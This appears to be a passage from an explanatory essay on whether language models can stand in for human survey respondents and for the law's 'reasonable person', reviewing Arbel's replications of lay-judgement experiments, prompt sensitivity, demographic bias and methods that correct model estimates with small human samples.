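In the opinion surveys, models often described groups less accurately than a single average would. They can still predict experiments well because subtracting one condition from another removes many of their errors. Suppose that people in group g give an average answer of b without a message and

b + τ + d

after reading it. Here b is the group's usual opinion, τ is the message's average effect on everyone, and d is how far this group's reaction differs from that average. The effect on the group is τ + d. A model can be badly wrong about b without affecting its prediction, as long as it makes the same error in both conditions. Averaging over all the groups then removes d as well.

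In the following invented example, a message raises support for a policy in two groups of equal size.

| | Group 1, no message | Group 1, message | Group 2, no message | Group 2, message | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 46% | 60% | 62% | 4 points |
| Model | 25% | 33% | 75% | 83% | 8 points |

The model makes the initial gap between the groups 50 points instead of 20. It also doubles the message's average effect and doesn't reproduce the message's threefold greater effect on the first group. But if a rival message moves real people by 2 points and the simulated respondents by 4, the model still identifies the better message.

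Some direct evidence indicates that models predict average effects better than differences in effect. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, as when a message persuades one group but not another. Interactions are also harder to detect in people because they are usually smaller, so some of the original interactions may have been false findings.

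Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were broadly accurate across demographic groups, and somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Accuracy across groups does not require information about how they differ. If most messages move Black and white Americans by similar amounts, a model that ignores race will predict the effect on both groups well.

### Forecasting an answer and measuring an opinion

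The disagreement over simulated respondents is partly explained by the difference between measuring and forecasting. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, says that a measurement must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts a quantity that does not exist yet. The number of ballots cast for a candidate will be a definite fact, but the share of likely voters who would choose the candidate today is much less definite. Forecasters may use any method that works, and some predict elections from economic growth and the president's approval rating without talking to voters. Those forecasts may be accurate, but the forecasters have not measured anyone's opinion.

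Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic disagreements are all about measurement. The *Nature* study fits this view because each prediction concerned a number that an experiment had produced, so Ashokkumar and colleagues could score it. A company that uses the same model to report what the public thinks of a tax presents the output as a measurement, and may never survey the public to check it.

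The boundary is less clear than this suggests. The effects in the *Nature* study are changes in survey answers, so the model predicted what a survey would record, which may not be a lasting change of mind. Polls also rely on prediction. In *Polls Without People* (2026), Recht describes how pollsters use statistical models to adjust for people who don't respond, and notes that the choice of model can change a result by much more than the reported margin of error. Recht also asks which should count as right when Pew's online panel and its digital twins disagree. But Pew's panel members gave their own answers, and a researcher can ask them what they meant.

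In practice, it matters most whether anyone will find out if the model is wrong. A researcher who uses GPT-4 to choose between two messages and then tests the winner on people will soon know. The next proposal would use models where nobody normally runs such a test.

### The reasonable person

Courts often judge whether conduct was appropriate by what a reasonable person would have done, understood or agreed to. Someone who causes an accident usually has to pay for the harm if they took less care than a reasonable person would. Courts apply similar tests to advertisements and contracts. In a well-known American case, a television advertisement offered prizes, including a fighter jet, for points collected from Pepsi. The judge, Kimba Wood, dismissed a customer's claim to the jet because no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. She decided this without evidence about how the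 advertisement's teenage audience had understood it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the reasonable person is a description of ordinary people or an ideal. An English court spoke in 1837 of a man of ordinary prudence, which sounds like a description. The American judge Learned Hand held a century later that common practice is never strictly the measure of reasonable care, because a whole trade may be careless. Hand's name is attached to a formula under which it is negligent to omit a precaution if

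B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the loss. Leaving out a $100 handrail that would prevent a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 injury is negligent, since 100 is less than 500, even if nobody else installs handrails.

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2025) argues that this debate has gone on partly for lack of data. Asking ordinary people what they consider reasonable is slow and expensive, so judges rely on their own intuitions. Arbel proposes asking language models instead, and compares the result to a dictionary that judges could consult.

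### Repeating three studies of lay judgement

To test the idea, Arbel repeated three published experiments with up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each answer came from a new session with no memory of the others, so a model could not compare two versions of a case and guess which difference was supposed to matter. Arbel ran every experiment once with detailed personas and once with none. One persona, Mary Alvarez, is a 61-year-old Protestant homeowner who leans towards the Democrats.

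In the first experiment, Christopher Jaeger asked people whether someone who had skipped a precaution was negligent. Jaeger varied whether 90 or 10 per cent of others took the precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. The table shows how much each change raised the negligence rating on a 21-point scale.

| | Common instead of rare | Cheap instead of costly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 |
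| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 |

Both people and models gave more weight to what others do than to cost. Arbel finds this impressive because legal textbooks teach the opposite, so a model that merely recited doctrine would not have matched people's judgments. With personas, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the two factors in the same order as people did.

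The models were much less accurate about the sizes of the effects, roughly doubling the effect of common practice and quadrupling that of cost. Arbel suggests that people may care about cost more than Jaeger's small study could detect. This can explain only part of the difference, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for people runs from −0.35 to 2.56, far below the models' 4.41. Relative to common practice, cost mattered twice as much to the models as to people, so the textbook still seems to have some influence on them.

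In the second experiment, originally by Roseanna Sommers, a customer buys something only to earn points for a trip and plans to give the item away. The sales clerk lies either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer (6.31 compared with 5.46 on a seven-point scale), yet they also thought the customer had consented more when told that lie (4.72 compared with 3.68). On each question, seven of Arbel's eight models reproduced the difference found in people's answers.

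The models got the direction of the difference right, at about a third of its size. But a court would want to know whether the customer consented, and on that question the models' answer was the opposite of people's. For the lie about points, people's average rating was 4.72, above the middle of the scale and on the side of consent. The models' average was 2.42, well on the other side.

The third experiment, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, concerned a customer who is promised no fees and then finds a $2.99 charge in the small print. Ordinary people thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had agreed to it, and rated it lowest for fairness. All eight models gave the same order, but so did the legally trained participants, so this doesn't show that the models sound like ordinary people rather than lawyers. Five models' ratings were closer to those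 of ordinary people and three models' ratings were closer to those of the lawyers, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Arbel's large number of simulated decisions gives precise estimates of these models' answers but adds little evidence about how well those answers match people's, because the thousands of sessions used only eight models. The design also lacks the best safeguard of the *Nature* study. Arbel took the experiments from law review articles that were several years old and may well have been in the models' training data, and running separate sessions doesn't remove a finding that a model learned in training. He accepts that he can't completely rule out such leakage. Repeating the exercise with unpublished experiments would address it.

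### What the tool would be for

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters, and he limits his proposals accordingly. A regulator could use a model to compare two versions of a disclosure, but should not rely on it to predict that one will raise average ratings of consent from 3.2 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, its survey of what consumers took the phrase to mean was about 25 years old. A model could have helped it decide whether to pay for a new survey. Wealthy litigants can already test their arguments in mock trials that cost $50,000 or more, and a tenant in a dispute over wear and tear could test an argument on simulated jurors.

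How much weight a model's answer deserves depends on the legal question. Some tests are meant to describe people, such as the test of whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, and Arbel thinks models are most useful there. Others are deliberately normative, such as Hand's formula or the constitutional limits on police searches. A model should not decide these, but a judge who departs from its answer could be expected to admit to choosing between values instead of reporting what everyone thinks. Negligence and consent are partly descriptive and partly normative. The model would never replace the judge, and Arbel wants real consultation when the stakes are high or a minority group is likely to be deeply affected.

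### Whose judgement the model averages

Critics have long argued that the reasonable person is really a reasonable man, and that the standard treats the majority's experience as neutral. Arbel acknowledges that models lean towards majority views and could reproduce the problem these critics describe. He also sees this leaning as partly an advantage, because the standard is supposed to reflect common opinion and judges are an unrepresentative elite.

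Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested this independently in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take, how many weeks a building project may run late and how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one. The models' answers were broadly within the range of people's, which supports Arbel. But the models' answers favoured the government and companies more than people's did, and were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues say these findings are suggestive and need confirmation.

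The models' answers were also more uniform, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Some uniformity was expected, because each model answered every question 20 times without a persona. Uniformity would still be a serious fault in a case like the one about the jet. To dismiss a claim without a trial, a judge has to find that *no* reasonable person could agree with it, so the judge needs to know how many people disagree with the average.

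Suppose viewers rate how serious the offer seemed from 1 to 7, with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.6. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 17 per cent are above the midpoint of 4. If a model's simulated ratings had the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 0.1 per cent would be above it. A judge relying on the model would conclude that almost nobody took the offer seriously, when about one viewer in six did.

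Arbel's remedy is to ask personas from minority groups the same question, compare their answers with the majority's, and check the results against real surveys. Asking the personas can't work without the survey check, because models misjudge demographic groups in opinion surveys. Simulated minority respondents may wrongly agree with the majority or disagree in a stereotyped way.

### Prediction in place of a jury

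Even an accurate prediction of a jury's verdict lacks some of what gives a real verdict its authority. Jurors are members of the community, they hear the evidence in the case, and they can change one another's minds. Americans have historically valued juries partly as a check on the government, and a tool that leans towards the government would suit that purpose badly.

Arbel answers that his simulated people would only inform a decision, as a survey or an expert witness does. Courts would disclose the model, the prompt and the personas, and both sides could challenge them, perhaps under the federal rule on court-appointed experts. He also asks critics to compare the tool with what judges use now, which is often their own intuition. That comparison is fair if judges treat the output as weak evidence, but they may give it more weight because a figure such as 68 per cent of teenagers looks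 like a survey result. Under Recht's distinction, the figure is a forecast of what a survey would find, and nobody will know how accurate it is unless someone runs the survey.

### How much the prompt decides

Arbel's own results show that the wording of a prompt can change the answer. Removing the personas raised the effect of cost from 4.41 to 6.75. Personas brought the models closer to people on cost but further away on common practice. In the experiment on consent, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reproduced the human pattern under one type of prompt and failed to under the other. Mistral Medium came closest to people on negligence, but Grok 4 Fast came closest on consent.

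Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, examined this problem more systematically by varying a few of the choices researchers make when they set up a simulated sample. The results varied substantially, without a clear pattern. A set-up could reproduce one feature of the human data very well and fail entirely on another. The set-ups that did best often contained little or no demographic information, although such information is supposed to make the simulated answers realistic. Cummins also applied the procedure to the 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues that made the method popular, and found that its conclusions also depended on these kinds of choices.

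In a court, this gives each side an incentive to search for a helpful prompt. If ten reasonable prompts each have an independent 20 per cent chance of producing the answer a lawyer wants, the chance that at least one will is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Disclosing the successful prompt doesn't reveal the ones that failed. The parties would do better to agree on the model and the wording before anyone sees an answer, much as researchers register an experiment's design in advance. Even then, Cummins's results suggest that a prompt's success on one question is not a good reason to choose it for another.

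Simulated respondents can also give consistent answers that differ from people's. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a survey about plant-based meat that Jahn and colleagues ran in three successive weeks, with people and with simulated respondents from three model families. When they generated all the simulated respondents from a single prompt, the answers passed 59 per cent of the consistency checks between weeks. The rate rose to 86 per cent when they first created a varied set of personas, almost matching the 87 per cent for people. But agreement between the simulated and human answers stayed below 0.50 on the researchers' scale in nearly every version.

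### Could the model change the norm it estimates?

A model's answer might also change what people consider reasonable. In *Beyond the Forecast* (2026), Recht describes writing down a forecast as the first step towards making it come true, and says the seminar examined how forecasts gain authority and shape the world they predict. Views of what is reasonable are especially open to this influence because people judge a precaution largely by how many others take it, as Jaeger's experiment found.

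The study by Patel and colleagues covers how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. Suppose tenants and landlords think 24 hours is reasonable, a model's estimate is 48, and courts adopt the model's figure. Landlords start to give 48 hours' notice to avoid being sued, and people get used to it. If the gap between public opinion and the model's figure closes by a fifth each year, after five years people will consider about 40 hours reasonable (48 − 24 × 0.8⁵). In a new survey, the model's error would be about 8 hours instead of 24, so the model would seem to have improved although only public opinion had changed.

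This is a hypothetical example, and the size of any such effect in law is unknown. Laws and ordinary court decisions change norms too, but they are easier to oppose than a figure presented as the public's own opinion, because people can usually identify the legislators or judges responsible and argue with them.

Arbel addresses the related problem that a model's training data become outdated as attitudes change. He suggests stating when the data end, avoiding subjects on which opinion is changing quickly, and retraining models regularly. These steps would not prevent the feedback, and retraining could strengthen it, because the newer text would include court decisions that relied on the older model. A better safeguard would be to keep surveying people in places where no court has used the model's figure, and compare their answers with those from places where one has.

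### Correcting a model with human answers

Researchers have had some success combining models with real participants. For example, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* that training models on individual people's answers from 210 earlier experiments improved the models' predictions for studies outside the training set.

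Another approach leaves the model as it is and corrects its average with a small human sample:

estimate = M + (H − m)

The estimate is M + (H − m), where H is the average answer of the people in the sample, m is the average of the model's predictions for those people, and M is the average of its predictions for a much larger group from the same population. Suppose the model predicts that 70 per cent of the larger group would consider a fee fair. It predicts 69 per cent for the 200 people in the sample, but only 55 per cent of them say it is fair. The estimate is then 70 + (55 − 69), or 56 per cent. If the people in the sample were chosen at random, the model's overall bias cancels out, however large it is. In an experiment, the researcher applies this method in each condition.

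How much this adds depends on how well the model predicts which people will give which answers. If that correlation is ρ and the researcher gives the predictions the best possible weight, n people provide as much information as

n / (1 − ρ²)

people would without the model. When statisticians tried a related method on three existing trials, the gain in one of them was equivalent to a sample nearly 60 per cent larger, which would take a correlation of about 0.6. The digital twins built from hundreds of each person's answers had an average correlation of only 0.20. At that level, 200 people would be worth about 208.

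In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka work out when several estimators of this kind improve precision, and provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and model predictions. These methods are safe because the human answers can correct the model's predictions. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out that random assignment guarantees that an experiment on real users measures the effect of a change, but once predictions replace the users' responses, the conclusion holds only if the predictions capture everything that matters about the change. Doctors face the same problem when they judge a drug by a blood test, since a drug can improve the test result without helping the patient.

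A human check on a legal question can also be cheaper than Arbel's argument suggests. He cites an estimate that each survey costs the federal government $65,000. Patel and colleagues paid their 500 participants an average of $12.57 an hour for less than seven minutes' work, or about $700 in total for answers to all 25 questions. That total excludes fees and the researchers' time, and people recruited online are not a random sample of the public. Their survey would still have been enough to reveal that a model had put the answer about consent on the wrong side of the scale.
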